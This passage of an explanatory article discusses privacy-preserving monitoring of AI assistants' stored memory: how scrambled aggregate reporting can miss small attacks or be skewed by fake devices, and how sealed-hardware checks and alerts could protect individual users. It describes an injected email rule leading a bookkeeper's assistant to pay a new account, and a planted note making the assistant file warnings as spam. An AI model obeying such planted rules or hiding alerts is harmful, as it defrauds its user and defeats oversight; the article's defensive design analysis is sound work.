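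Small attacks still go undetected, because a note on 50 laptops adds about 25 yes answers, while chance alone typically moves the total by nearly 1,400. Somebody could also use an open-source agent to distort the count. Each fake device that always reports yes adds 1.5 to the estimate, so 10,000 of them would falsely indicate an attack on 15,000 laptops. In Europe, the agent maker would probably need consent even for a scrambled answer.

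### One person's laptop

Neither company offers its new design to individuals. Axios reports that OpenAI's design covers eligible businesses and programmers but not ChatGPT's consumer plans. PYMNTS says that Anthropic's June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't business customers. So if someone keeps an assistant's memory on a laptop but uses Fable through a personal subscription, Anthropic still keeps a copy of every note the assistant loads.

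A version for individuals could work well against a compromise. For example, a check in sealed hardware might detect that the bookkeeper's assistant is about to pay a new account because of a rule that came from an email. Only the bookkeeper would receive the alert, so it could include the full text of the rule and the email.

But the bookkeeper has no security team to interpret an alert, so the alert has to include instructions, such as phoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice. It should also arrive by a route the agent doesn't control. An assistant that reads and sorts the inbox might file the warning away, especially if the attacker has planted a note that such warnings are spam. The software could hold the payment until the bookkeeper responds, so that the money isn't sent if the alert goes unread.

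Misuse is a much harder case. A company can send the alert to someone other than the employee it concerns, but on a personal laptop the person who would receive the alert is usually the person it concerns. For the alert to have any effect, some of it has to go to the provider, as in OpenAI's design.

The provider would then have to act on a label without reading the content behind it. When misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, as they would be with a scan of the device, and the provider couldn't tell which flags were correct. A bank wrongly accused of misuse can contest the accusation through its lawyers and account manager, but a person might lose an assistant that handles their bills and appointments, and could get it back only by showing a stranger the notes they had wanted to keep private.

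The provider should therefore take milder action against individuals when a signal is its only evidence. It could refuse the dangerous request or ask the owner to confirm their identity, and close an account only after repeated severe alerts. The owner could appeal to an independent reviewer bound to secrecy, without having to show the notes to the provider.

Storage is a more practical difficulty, because a laptop, unlike a company's cloud account, may be asleep, lost or wiped when the check needs last month's records. For some kinds of misuse, the sealed hardware could instead keep an encrypted running score for each account and discard the text. This would miss attacks that show up only when requests are read together, and an owner could reset the score by opening a new account.
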